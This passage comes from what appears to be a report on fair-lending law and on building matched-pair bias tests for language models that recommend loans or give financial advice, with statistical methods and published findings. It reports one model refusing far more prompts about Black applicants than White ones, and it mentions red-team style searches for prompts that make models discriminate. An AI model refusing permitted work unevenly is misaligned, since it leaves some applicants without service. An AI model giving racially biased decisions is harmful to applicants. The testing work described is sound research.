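Regulation B no longer recognizes disparate impact, which it had recognized since 1977 under the name "effects test". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reversed the position in a rule published in April 2026, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on July 21.

The CFPB's main argument is that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not refer to the effects of an action. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws that do, such as the Fair Housing Act, which includes the phrase "otherwise make unavailable". Opponents point to a 1976 Senate report that left courts free to consider the effects of a creditor's practices. They also argue that the Court allowed these claims under a section of the Fair Housing Act that does not itself mention effects. The CFPB replies that closely connected provisions in that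 law showed that the section covered effects.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) allows disparate-impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have accepted such claims under the Act, and two have assumed without deciding that they are possible. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency's revised rule. On October 29, two civil rights and community development groups sued to overturn the rule, the second suit against it (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). For now, the Act shields lenders from civil liability under it when they follow the official commentary in good faith.

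That protection does not extend to other laws. Disparate-impact claims remain available under the Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages, and under some state laws, which can also cover car loans, credit cards and student loans. In 2025, for example, Massachusetts settled with the student lender Earnest over its underwriting model. New Jersey has a new disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A lender that operates in several states would be unwise to stop calculating approval ratios.

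The new rule also leaves unclear how to treat a model that refuses more applicants whose names suggest they are Black. The commentary now covers neutral criteria only if they work as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on protected characteristics, so a lender could argue that nobody intended this result. The better argument seems to be that a name has no bearing on repayment, so the model is responding to race itself, and disparate treatment requires no conscious intent. The lender's position would also weaken once its own tests had revealed the pattern. There is no such doubt about proxies when the model responds to a stated label such as "Black applicant".

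### What a refusal letter must explain

The April rule did not change the requirements for denial reasons. A lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant they have the right to ask for them. Under the commentary published by the Federal Reserve, the reasons must be the main ones and must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is a sufficient reason.

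The reasons that language models give could break these requirements in several ways. In the mortgage experiment, the models could choose "credit history" even though they had not been given any, so that reason could not describe a factor used in the decision. A lender may not give "incomplete application" as its reason when the file contained enough information for a decision, and "other" is hardly specific on its own.

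The reason a model gives for a decision can be true of the applicant without explaining the decision. If a model approves one application in a matched pair and refuses the other, citing high debts, the debts cannot explain the difference because they appear in both applications. Testers therefore need to compare reasons as well as approvals.

The commentary distinguishes scoring systems, which must meet statistical criteria, from all others, which it calls "judgmental". An off-the-shelf language model is not fitted to past loans, so it is probably a judgmental system. The reasons given under a judgmental system must relate to factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". An underwriter who copies a model's reasons into a letter without checking the file may fail this requirement, even if the reasons sound plausible.

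### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU AI Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine training data for possible bias and make human oversight possible. Lenders that use these systems have separate duties, and a lender that turns a general-purpose model into a credit-scoring tool can also take on the developer's duties. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest, so lenders should confirm the date in the current consolidated text.

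Other EU law applies regardless of that date. Anti-discrimination directives already cover the sale of goods and services. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply through national law from November 20, 2026, lets consumers ask for an explanation and a human review if their credit assessment involved automated processing.

The UK relies mainly on general law. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits direct discrimination, which resembles disparate treatment, and indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. If a firm's rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, the firm can defend it by showing that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty also requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor whether some groups get worse outcomes.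 UK lenders therefore still have to look at group outcomes for every kind of consumer loan, whereas Regulation B no longer requires this of US lenders.

### Why open-ended advice is harder to judge

Discrimination law developed around decisions such as who gets a job or a loan. Zollo and colleagues observe that generated text often does not correspond to any such decision. Equalizing a model's performance across groups may not prevent unfair outcomes either. In one of their case studies, a model that met this kind of standard could still lead an employer to select fewer Black and Hispanic job candidates.

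Financial advice has no approval rate and usually no outcome like repayment, so approval ratios, error rates and calibration can't be applied directly, but testers can still use matched pairs. If a chatbot suggests putting $12,000 a year into stock funds for one saver and $9,000 for an otherwise identical saver with a woman's name, the tester can object without knowing which figure is better. The tester still has to turn the text into numbers, and differences in tone or detail may matter as much as differences in dollar amounts.

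The law applies more clearly to advice from a lender's own chatbot. The official commentary gives two examples of disparate treatment that involve only information. In one, a lender tells minority applicants about subprime loans but tells similar nonminority applicants about a wider range of loans. In the other, it gives men more comprehensive information than women. If a chatbot evaluates a customer's details and says the lender would refuse a loan, the conversation counts as an application and the rules on denial reasons apply. This depends on how the lender responds, not on what the customer asked. The credit statute applies only to credit, so it doesn't cover a general chatbot's advice on savings or funds.

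Suitability duties, which require an adviser's recommendation to fit the particular customer, fill part of this gap. In the United States, Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to have a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation is in the customer's best interest, given their age, finances, goals, time horizon and tolerance for risk. Investment advisers owe a broader duty of loyalty and care, and the UK and EU have their own suitability rules. These duties apply to regulated firms and advisers, and it is much less clear whether they apply to the developer of a general chatbot.

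Matched pairs show whether a model treats two versions of a customer alike, but not whether its advice suits them. A model could advise both versions to put their emergency savings into a single stock, which would be terrible advice despite the equal treatment. Suitability also makes some differences legitimate. A 60-year-old and a 26-year-old should often get different advice, so testers cannot use age as an identity cue in the same way as race. Sex is harder because women live longer on average and may need larger retirement savings. Testers should decide in advance whether to allow for that.

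### Using protected characteristics to correct a disparity

The case for using protected characteristics is that ignoring them can make a model less accurate. Suppose 86% of men and 94% of women with identical files repay their loans. If there are equal numbers of men and women, a model without data on sex will estimate a repayment rate of about 90% for everyone. It passes the matched-pair standard but overstates the risk of lending to women. Coots and colleagues found this kind of error in their audit of an online lending platform, where risk estimates were too high for women and too low for Black borrowers. Adding race and gender to the model would correct both errors but violate fair lending law.

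The correction would help women and hurt Black borrowers, whose estimated risk would rise. Anyone who supports using race to make estimates accurate has to accept that result. A lender could instead use race only to help disadvantaged groups, but that would need a different justification.

One objection to using race in lending decisions is that charging an applicant more because of race is what the law exists to prevent, even if the average for the group is accurate. Lenders also often don't know an applicant's race, and inferring it from names and addresses introduces new errors. The CFPB worries that disparate-impact liability itself pushes lenders toward considering protected characteristics, and the Mortgage Bankers Association makes the same complaint about New Jersey's rule. Opponents of the CFPB's change answered that the agency had offered no examples of lenders doing this.

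US law has moved further against such corrections. Special purpose credit programs had allowed lenders to reserve some loans for groups that would otherwise struggle to get credit. The April rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex as a condition of eligibility in programs designed to meet special social needs. In June the agency also withdrew its guidance on these programs, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026). The EU AI Act is more permissive, letting developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards.

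Whether using a protected characteristic is defensible depends largely on where it enters the process. Regulation B lets lenders collect otherwise forbidden information for a self-test, provided they don't use it to evaluate applicants. A matched-pair test with invented applicants uses nobody's real data. Adjusting a model during training, as Alcarva did, uses group membership to build the model but doesn't require it when someone applies. The legality of this approach in the United States is less certain. Adding an applicant's race to a prompt so that a language model can compensate for its bias would make race part of the lending decision, which is the hardest use to defend.

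## Building and scoring a scenario test

The matched-pair test comes from research on hiring. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They adapted real résumés from job sites, swapping schools and employers between the two cities so that none described a real person. They then gave each résumé a typically White or Black name at random. Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in the résumés could not explain the gap.

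An employer would have noticed the same résumé arriving under two names, but a language model won't, provided each request starts a new session.

The tester has to decide on the use, the cases, the identity cue, the output format, the number of runs, the analysis and the pass mark, in roughly that order. The tester should record these decisions in a dated plan before the first real run. Otherwise, the tester can end up d-hacking, as described earlier, by choosing the measure after seeing which one the model passes.

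### Defining the use and collecting cases

A result applies to one use of one model, so the description of that use should be specific. A good description would be "the model reads a home purchase application and recommends approval or denial, with up to four reasons, to an underwriter who has the full file"; "mortgage underwriting" is too vague. The test should use the same model version, prompt and fields as the working system. Agarwal and colleagues put all their prompts in one generic chat format instead of each model's own, and they acknowledge that this may have changed their results.

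The cases should resemble the ones the model will meet in practice. Real files combine income and debt realistically, but public ones have gaps. The HMDA records contain no credit scores, and Agarwal and colleagues note that their models may have relied more on the neighborhood as a result. Simulated files avoid this problem. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* drew 200 profiles from the averages and correlations in real loan data, because a grid of all possible combinations would have included implausible borrowers. Even so, the researchers discarded three profiles as near-duplicates or implausible, such as an applicant aged over 100.

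The number of prompts in a test can also overstate how much it covers. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) combined 12 credit files with 40 pairs of first and last names to make 480 lending prompts. That is a reasonable number of prompts, but they point out that it covers only 12 sets of finances.

The test should include a higher proportion of borderline applicants than is found among real customers, since a name can change a yes-or-no answer only where the finances leave some doubt. The tester then has to correct for this when estimating the effect on real customers. If the model treats the groups differently in 10% of borderline cases and never in clear ones, and a fifth of real applications are borderline, it treats the groups differently in 2% of real applications.

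### Choosing the identity cue

Every identity cue changes something besides identity, and the more realistic cues tend to change more.

| Identity cue | Realism | What else it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Stated label, such as "Black applicant" | Low in loan files, moderate in chats | Little in the text, but the model may recognize a test and answer more carefully |
| Name | High | Apparent class, nationality or religion |
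| Neighborhood | High for mortgages | Local incomes and expected property values |
| Dialect | High in chats, low on forms | Grammar, formality and reading level |
| Prompts written by real users | Highest | Goals, knowledge, topic and amount of detail |

The choice of demographic cue can reverse a test's conclusion about bias. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice, signaling race through labels, names, dialect or earlier conversations. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues led to opposite conclusions about which race got better outcomes. A tester who used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about a third of the time. None of the tasks involved lending, but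 nothing suggests that loan prompts would avoid this problem.

Some cues are also much weaker than others. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users in 99.3% of prompts with a label, 8.6% to 35.6% of those with names, depending on the list of names, and 9.7% of those with dialect. If a test finds no gap with names, the model may simply not have inferred race from them. But a model's guesses don't fully show what influences its answers. OLMo 2 7B never guessed that a user was Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models. It may have been responding to informality or sentence structure.

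#### Names

Bertrand and Mullainathan used Massachusetts birth records to find names that were much more common in one racial group than the other. They then asked 30 people in Chicago about each name and dropped those, such as Maurice and Jerome, that few people recognized as Black. This check matters because names vary a great deal in how strongly they signal race. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) found that people were less likely to perceive Jalen and Nia as Black than DaShawn and Tanisha, names that less educated mothers choose more often. Some names are also ambiguous about religion. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) gives the example of Sameer, which suggests a Hindu in some communities and a Muslim in others.

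People also infer class from names. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, collected 151,899 judgments of 1,000 names and found that Americans associated Black and Hispanic names with less education and lower income. They still associated Black names with a lower class when the survey stated the person's education, although an Ivy League degree made the difference much smaller. Bertrand and Mullainathan had found little relationship between callbacks for a name and the education of mothers who chose it. Both findings could be right, since people's impressions of a name need not match the facts about the people who have it. Class is less of a guess when a loan file states income and debts, but testers should still use many names from a range of backgrounds.

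#### Neighborhoods and other proxies

Agarwal and colleagues paired minority census tracts with mostly White tracts in the same metropolitan area whose relative incomes were within 10% of theirs, so that the test could change the neighborhood without changing its wealth. Applications from tracts without a match were dropped. In Texas, these made up about 53% of the eligible applications from Hispanic tracts, and those neighborhoods may differ from the ones that stayed in the test.

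A university can also serve as a proxy for race, but a poorly chosen pair changes other traits too. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* used Howard University, which is historically Black, and Brigham Young University, where nearly all students are Latter-day Saints, so its pair differs in religion as well as race.

#### Dialect and real prompts

Using dialect to signal a group means rewriting the whole request, and there is no obvious equivalent for the comparison group. Tonneau and colleagues compared African American English with standard English, which is not specifically White. A label can be a stronger cue than dialect. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports that describing someone as a dialect speaker increased bias more than writing in the dialect did.

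Prompts written by real users are closest to actual use, but they don't form matched pairs because people ask about different things. Stanford GSB, describing the study by Choukhmane and colleagues, reports that women more often used words such as "family", "grocery" and "loan", while men more often mentioned "portfolio" and "crypto". To separate the effect of gender from the effect of what people wrote, Choukhmane and colleagues also attached different gender labels to the same prompt. The labels accounted for one-third of the gender difference in recommended stock holdings, and the prompts for two-thirds. A test that varied only the labels would have missed the larger part. Whether that part is unfair is debatable, since people with different goals should get different advice.

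A sensible minimum for loan tests is to use names and neighborhoods as cues, plus a stated label to check that the model responds to an explicit cue. For advice tests, the minimum is labels and real prompts. The tester should report results for each cue separately, as Tonneau and colleagues recommend, because opposite effects could cancel out in an average.

### Building the pairs and the controls

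Software should create both versions from one template and then compare them, since a name can also appear in an email address and a change of sex may require new pronouns. Every group must get the same applications. Vohra and Ravikiran report that in a side test of reworded instructions, they had by chance put Black names on weaker job applications, and one wording seemed to lower the ratings for those names by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. When they compared ratings of the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01.

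A third, "unspecified" version of each case, with no identity cue, helps show whether a model favors one group or penalizes the other. For example, a model might approve 71% of applications with a group A cue and 67% of the same applications with a group B cue. An approval rate of 71% without a cue would suggest that the model penalizes B, while 67% would suggest that it favors A.

The unspecified version also shows which group the model's default treatment most resembles. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) had GPT-4o advise invented Indian customers and estimate how much wealth they would have if they followed the advice. The estimates averaged 209,000 rupees for the General category, which covers the more advantaged castes, and 127,000 for the disadvantaged Scheduled Castes. With no caste stated, the average was 241,000. The model evidently treated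 an unspecified customer much like an advantaged one, so leaving the field blank is not neutral. The dataset has no unspecified version for gender, so it can't show whether the model raised its estimates for men or lowered them for women.

Two further controls show whether the test works. A placebo pair changes the name but not the group, for example from one typically White name to another. This measures how often any small edit changes the answer. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* used such pairs to check that its findings were not simply caused by different wording. A planted gap is a disparity of known size that the tester adds to the data to see whether the analysis detects it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted a gap of 0.50 in a set of rankings and measured 0.48, but they could not distinguish planted gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero.

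### Fixing the output format

The test should ask for answers in the format the lender will use, because a model can behave differently depending on whether it approves, rates or ranks applicants. Approve-or-deny answers are easy to count, but a rating from 1 to 5 is more sensitive to small differences in how the model treats applicants. If the tester has access to the model's probabilities, the probability of "approve" is even more sensitive and takes no extra work to record.

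A test that asks a model to rank applicants side by side needs to vary their finances and rotate the order in which they are listed. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under different names and allowed ties, the models tied them every time. The models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties did not show that they were suppressing a racial preference. When the applications did differ in the rankings, the first one listed gained 0.11 places on average.

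*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* allowed its models to answer only with a number or with "yes" or "no", which prevents refusals and makes answers easy to read. If the deployed system allows free text, the test should too, and the tester should count refusals and unreadable answers for each group, because a chatbot that declines to help one group more often is treating that group worse.

### Scoring more than approvals

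#### Denial reasons

A model can deny two groups equally often and still give one of them worse explanations. In the mortgage experiment, Mistral-7B denied the two versions at nearly the same rate but gave more reasons for the minority-neighborhood version. Agarwal and colleagues compared reasons only in pairs where the model had denied both versions, so they were always comparing the same applicants. They counted the reasons and tested each reason separately.

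They also measured how closely the model's reasons matched the real lender's, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of reasons on both lists divided by the number of distinct reasons across the two. If the model cites debt and collateral while the lender cited debt and credit history, the lists share one reason out of three, so the similarity is 0.33. This checks realism, not correctness, because the lender's reasons may have been biased too.

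#### Rates and amounts

A model can favor one group in approvals and another in interest rates. At low credit scores, one model in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* was more confident about approving Black applicants than White applicants but offered the Black applicants higher rates.

For dollar amounts, the tester should calculate the difference within each pair and report both the mean and the median. In Mahajan's gender comparison, the mean estimate of customers' initial resources was 60.1% higher for men, while the median was 8.0% higher. A minority of very large estimates must account for much of the 60.1% gap.

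#### Tone and framing

Tone is the hardest to score. Keyword counts are easy to run but crude, and Mahajan found little gender difference in the topics they picked up. According to a second language model that compared the replies, women more often got cautious advice about saving, and men more often got advice about investing. Human reviewers agreed with 97% of the model's judgments in a sample of 200. That is encouraging, though reviewers who can see those judgments may tend to agree with them. The second model may also reproduce stereotypes, so the tester should remove names and pronouns from the replies before the model compares them.

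Paired replies to men and women in Mahajan's data had an average text similarity of 0.44, where 1 means the same mix of words. Two replies to the same prompt can also differ, so this score means little without the similarity between such replies for comparison.

### Repeating runs

A model that picks tokens with some randomness might have a 70% chance of approving an application whatever the applicant's name. If a tester repeatedly runs the same application under two names, the paired answers will differ in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of pairs. If the model is biased, with a 75% chance of approval for one name and 65% for the other, they will differ in 42.5%. The share of pairs that differ is therefore almost useless for detecting bias here unless the tester compares it with the share for two runs of the same version. The gap in approval rates is far more informative because it rises from 0 to 10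 percentage points.

Setting the temperature to zero reduces this noise but doesn't always remove it. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that two of the services they used added randomness they could not control. Hosted models can also change during a test, and *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) notes that testers cannot tell from outputs alone whether the provider replaced the model or changed how it runs. Alternating between the two versions of each case, instead of running all of one group first, keeps such a change from being mistaken for a gap between groups.

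Repeated runs are no substitute for more cases. If the true gap varies between cases with variance s², and random variation adds variance w² to the difference within one pair, the estimated average gap has variance

(s² + w²/r) / n

for n cases with r runs each. More runs shrink only the second term, while more cases shrink both. For a fixed number of requests, new cases are always at least as good for measuring the average. Repeats are still worth having for a sample of cases, to measure w² and to find individual applications where the name matters.

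### Analyzing 1,000 pairs

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 matched pairs and gets these results:

| | Approved as group B | Denied as group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved as group A** | 640 | 70 |
| **Denied as group A** | 30 | 260 |

The model denies 290 applications as group A and 330 as group B, or 29% and 33%, a gap of 4 percentage points. McNemar's test shows whether chance could plausibly produce it. The 900 pairs with the same answer in both versions carry no information about which group the model favors, so the test uses only the other 100. If identity made no difference, each of those would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b pairs denied only as group B and c denied only as group A, the statistic is

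(b − c)² / (b + c) = (70 − 30)² / 100 = 16.

Chance alone would produce a value this large about 6 times in 100,000. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 2.1 to 5.9 points. If an analyst ignored the pairing and treated the answers as 2,000 unrelated applications, the p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large by chance) would be about 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

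The approval ratio is 67/71, or 0.94, which is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. With group A at 71%, group B would fail the rule only if its approval rate fell below 56.8%, a gap of over 14 points. The rule is far too loose for a test in which the applicants are identical except for the cue.

McNemar's test can also miss differences that cancel out. If the 100 differing pairs had split 50 to 50, the statistic would be zero, although the model gave different answers in a tenth of the cases. Placebo pairs and repeated runs would show whether those differences were noise or the model favored different groups in different circumstances. When few pairs differ, an exact version of the test based on coin-toss probabilities is safer. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, only 22 of 1,500 pairs differed, 12 one way and 10 the other, which is well within chance.

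Bertrand and Mullainathan ran a similar check on the job advertisements in their study. Employers favored the White applicants in 111 cases and the Black applicants in 46, a split that would almost never occur by chance.

### Finding where the gap lies

An average gap can hide a much larger one among some applicants. To look for it, the tester can fit a regression, a formula that estimates how several factors together relate to the outcome:

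Y = α + βB + Σ γₖSₖ + Σ δₖ(B × Sₖ) + ε.

Y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial, B is 1 for the group B version, and Sₖ is 1 if the applicant's credit score is in band k. One band is the reference and has no term of its own, and ε is what the formula doesn't explain. The gap is β in the reference band and β + δₖ in band k. B × Sₖ is called an interaction because it lets the effect of identity depend on the credit score.

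The 1,000 pairs might break down like this:

| Credit score | Pairs | Denied only as B | Denied only as A | Approval gap for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 620 | 200 | 6 | 4 | −1 point |
| 620 to 719 | 400 | 58 | 18 | −10 points |
| 720 and above | 400 | 6 | 8 | +0.5 points |

With the lowest band as the reference, β is −1 point and δ for the middle band is −9. Nearly the whole gap comes from applicants in the middle band, where it is 10 points, compared with an average of 4. A single straight-line term for credit score would miss this pattern because the gap widens and then closes. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* used bands in its regression and added income, loan size, loan-to-value ratio and location as controls. In an exact matched pair, these controls cancel out of the average gap, but the tester can use them in the same way to check whether the gap varies with income or debt.

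Better credentials can also help one group less than another. In the résumé study, higher-quality résumés raised callback rates from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names.

The two answers in a pair are related, and so are answers that share a name, so the analysis has to use clustering, which treats related answers as a group when calculating uncertainty. *Auditing a Moving Target* clusters its results on 36 names because each name has a fixed gender and origin. If a test has two groups with five names each, it compares only ten names, even if it uses a thousand loan files.

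### How many pairs to run

The number of pairs depends on the smallest gap worth detecting, d, and the share of pairs expected to differ, q. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs roughly

n = 7.84 × q / d².

If 10% of pairs differ, detecting a 4-point gap takes about 490 pairs, a 2-point gap 1,960 and a 1-point gap 7,840. Halving the gap quadruples the number of pairs needed. A small pilot can estimate the share of pairs that differ (q), as long as the tester leaves the pilot cases out of the final results. Using well over the minimum number of pairs is wise. For example, *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) calculated a minimum of 10,612 applications and used 36,880.

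Each subgroup that matters needs enough pairs of its own. The smallest subgroup in Agarwal and colleagues' study, Black neighborhoods in California, had 44 pairs. If 10% of those pairs differed (about four), the exact p-value would be 0.125 even if all four differences disadvantaged the same group.

### Correcting for many comparisons

A tester who makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the model is perfectly fair. Two common corrections are Holm's method, which limits the chance of any false alarm, and the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps the tester reports.

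Holm's method and the Benjamini–Hochberg method both start by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. Suppose 15 comparisons, the number of state and group combinations in the mortgage experiment, give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.008, 0.012 and eleven others above 0.05. Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/15 = 0.0033, the next with 0.05/14 = 0.0036, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The second p-value fails, so only one gap remains significant. Benjamini–Hochberg compares the k-th smallest with 0.05 × k/15 and keeps everything up to the last one that passes. The fourth p-value, 0.012, is below its limit of 0.0133, so four gaps remain significant.

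For screening a lending model, Benjamini–Hochberg is usually the better choice, since overlooking a real gap is worse than investigating a false one. Holm's method can be very strict in small studies. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) reports an odds ratio of 3.25 that would have been significant as a single test but was not after a Holm correction for twelve tests.

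A tester can abuse either method by adding pointless comparisons until a real gap no longer counts as significant. The plan should therefore list the comparisons in advance and name one or two main ones. Vohra and Ravikiran did this, and kept the tests they added later separate from the 36 they had planned.

### Setting the pass mark

A result that isn't statistically significant does not establish that a model is fair, because a small test can miss a real gap between groups. The tester should instead have to show that any gap is small, using an equivalence test. The test plan sets a margin, such as 2 percentage points, and the model passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies within that margin.

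In the 1,000-pair example, the interval runs from 2.4 to 5.6 points, so the model fails. If the 100 differing pairs had split evenly, the model would have passed. If they had split 54 to 46, McNemar's test would have shown no significant difference, but the interval would have run from −0.8 to 2.4 points. That result would be inconclusive, and the tester should run more pairs.

The 2-point margin is a judgment about how small a gap the test must rule out, not a permitted amount of discrimination. A lender that finds a reliable 1-point penalty for Black names should still fix it. The plan needs separate pass marks for reasons, rates and amounts, since a model that passes on approvals may fail on these.

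Combining everything into one score is risky. The testing tool in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) marks each comparison as pass, investigate or fail, and calculates

(3 × fails + investigates) / (3 × all comparisons).

The scoring method labels a system low risk if its score is below 0.15. With 90 comparisons, a hiring model could fail 13 outright, pass the rest and score 0.144, even if all 13 failures concerned the same group. A lending model should fail overall if it fails any main comparison.

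The tester should also set aside some cases and names before starting. After a failure, someone will probably rewrite the prompt until the model passes, and it may then pass only on the cases they used. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* held back 40% of its names and financial profiles when searching for prompts that would make a model discriminate, and a search for prompts that make a model fair needs the same precaution.

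## What tests of loan recommendations have found

Published tests of loan recommendations have produced widely different results. One language model denied the same applications up to 20.6 percentage points more often when they came from a minority neighborhood, while another approved applicants with Black and White names at nearly the same rate. The four studies compared here all cover US mortgages and focus mainly on race, and none tested a system in use at a lender.

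### Stated race in eight older models

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) ran the main experiments for *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* in April 2024 and last revised the paper in August 2025. Their figures are out of date because they describe models released in 2023 and early 2024. They are still useful because no other lending test has compared so many commercial models on the same applications.

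The researchers drew 1,000 applications from the 2022 HMDA data and made six versions of each, combining two races (Black and White) with three credit scores (640, 715 and 790), which they had to supply themselves. A score of 715 is roughly the US average. Each prompt explicitly stated the applicant's race, along with the income, debts, loan amount, home value and state. The model returned a 1 or a 0 for approval and an interest rate from a list of rates between 3% and 10%.

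GPT-4 Turbo, the main model in the study, approved 96% of the White versions and 87% of the Black ones, a gap of 8.5 points before rounding. It also suggested rates that were 35 basis points higher for Black applicants. (A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.) To show how large these gaps are, Bowen and colleagues converted them into credit-score points. Raising the score by 61 points increased approvals by 4.3 percentage points, so the racial gap was worth about

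8.5 / 4.3 × 61 ≈ 120 credit-score points.

The gap in rates was worth about 30.

Both gaps were larger for weaker applicants. At a credit score of 654, Black applicants were 13.3 percentage points less likely to be approved, and their interest rates were 47 basis points higher. On a loan of $334,000, the average in the data, that difference would add about $35,700 in interest over 30 years.

GPT-4 Turbo approved nearly every White applicant with a good credit score, which left little room for a racial gap in approvals among applicants with good scores. When the researchers measured the racial penalty in odds instead of percentage points, it hardly varied with credit score in one analysis and varied modestly in another. The model may have given race much the same weight at every score, with more effect on applicants who were already close to refusal. Interest rates were not subject to the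 same limit, and the racial gap in them did widen as scores fell.

Further versions of the prompt named other groups or left out race. Compared with applicants whose race was not stated, Black applicants had an approval rate 7.7 percentage points lower and White applicants had one 0.8 points higher, so most of the gap between the two groups was a penalty on Black applicants. Hispanic applicants' approval rate was 1.2 points below that of applicants with no stated race, and their interest rates were 12 basis points higher. Asian applicants were approved about as often as those with no stated race and got slightly lower interest rates. In separate tests, the researchers found no significant difference between men and women, but 70-year-olds had an approval rate 1.6 points lower than 30-year-olds and interest rates 17 basis points higher.

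The seven other models gave very different approval gaps:

| Model | Approval gap against Black applicants (points) | Extra interest for Black applicants (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 31.9 | 47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 8.3 | 37 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | −0.3 (not significant) | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 8.5 | 35 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.1 | 19 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.8 | 24 |
| Llama 3 8B | None (approved everyone) | 7 |
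| Llama 3 70B | 0.3 (not significant) | 24 |

All eight models recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, including the three with no detectable gap in approvals. Llama 3 70B would have passed a test that counted only approvals, although it recommended rates about a quarter of a percentage point higher for Black applicants.

Claude 3 Opus also answered almost every prompt about a White applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant, even after up to ten attempts. Its refusals often included the explanation that race should not play a part in lending decisions. That principle is reasonable, but a lender using the model would have had to process many Black applicants' files another way.

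Across the models, the average approval gap was equivalent to 52 credit-score points, and the average gap in rates to 22 or 24 (the paper gives both figures). The approval average is a poor guide because the conversion divides each gap by the effect of the credit score, so a weak effect makes a small gap look large. Claude 3 Sonnet approved 97% of applications and the score had little effect on its decisions, so its gap of 1.1 percentage points converts to about 75 credit-score points. The unconverted gaps in the table are easier to compare.

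The results also changed over time. When Bowen and colleagues reran the GPT-4 Turbo test in July 2024, the approval gap had grown from 8.5 to 13.5 percentage points and the interest rate gap from 35 to 44 basis points. Conference slides of the same title by Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) repeat the April results and add no newer models.

### A comparison with real lenders

A biased language model might still be no worse than the lenders it would assist. To check this, Bowen and colleagues matched 1,000 approved loans from the 2022 data with Freddie Mac records, which include borrowers' real credit scores. They then asked GPT-4 Turbo to suggest an interest rate for each loan, once with the borrower's race and once without.

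When the prompt left out race, the model's rates averaged 30 basis points higher for Black borrowers. Most of that gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for credit scores, debts and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. The remaining gap of about 5 basis points could easily be due to chance. When the prompt included race, a gap of 43 basis points remained after the same adjustments. The real lenders' gap was 3 basis points, which could also be due to chance.

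The lenders' result fits other research on human and automated lending. Using confidential application data, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) found in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* that observable risk factors explained most of the racial disparities in lenders' denials. A lender that gave GPT-4 Turbo an applicant's race would therefore probably have made its pricing less fair.

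Bowen and colleagues also argue that the higher rates made no business sense, because Black and White borrowers fell behind on payments about equally often. The data do not firmly support this. About 10% of all borrowers fell behind at some point. The estimated rate was 1.1 percentage points higher for Black borrowers, but the uncertainty range extends from about 7 points lower to 9 points higher. The case against the model does not depend on this argument, since US law forbids charging someone more because of race.

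### Interest rates from five open models

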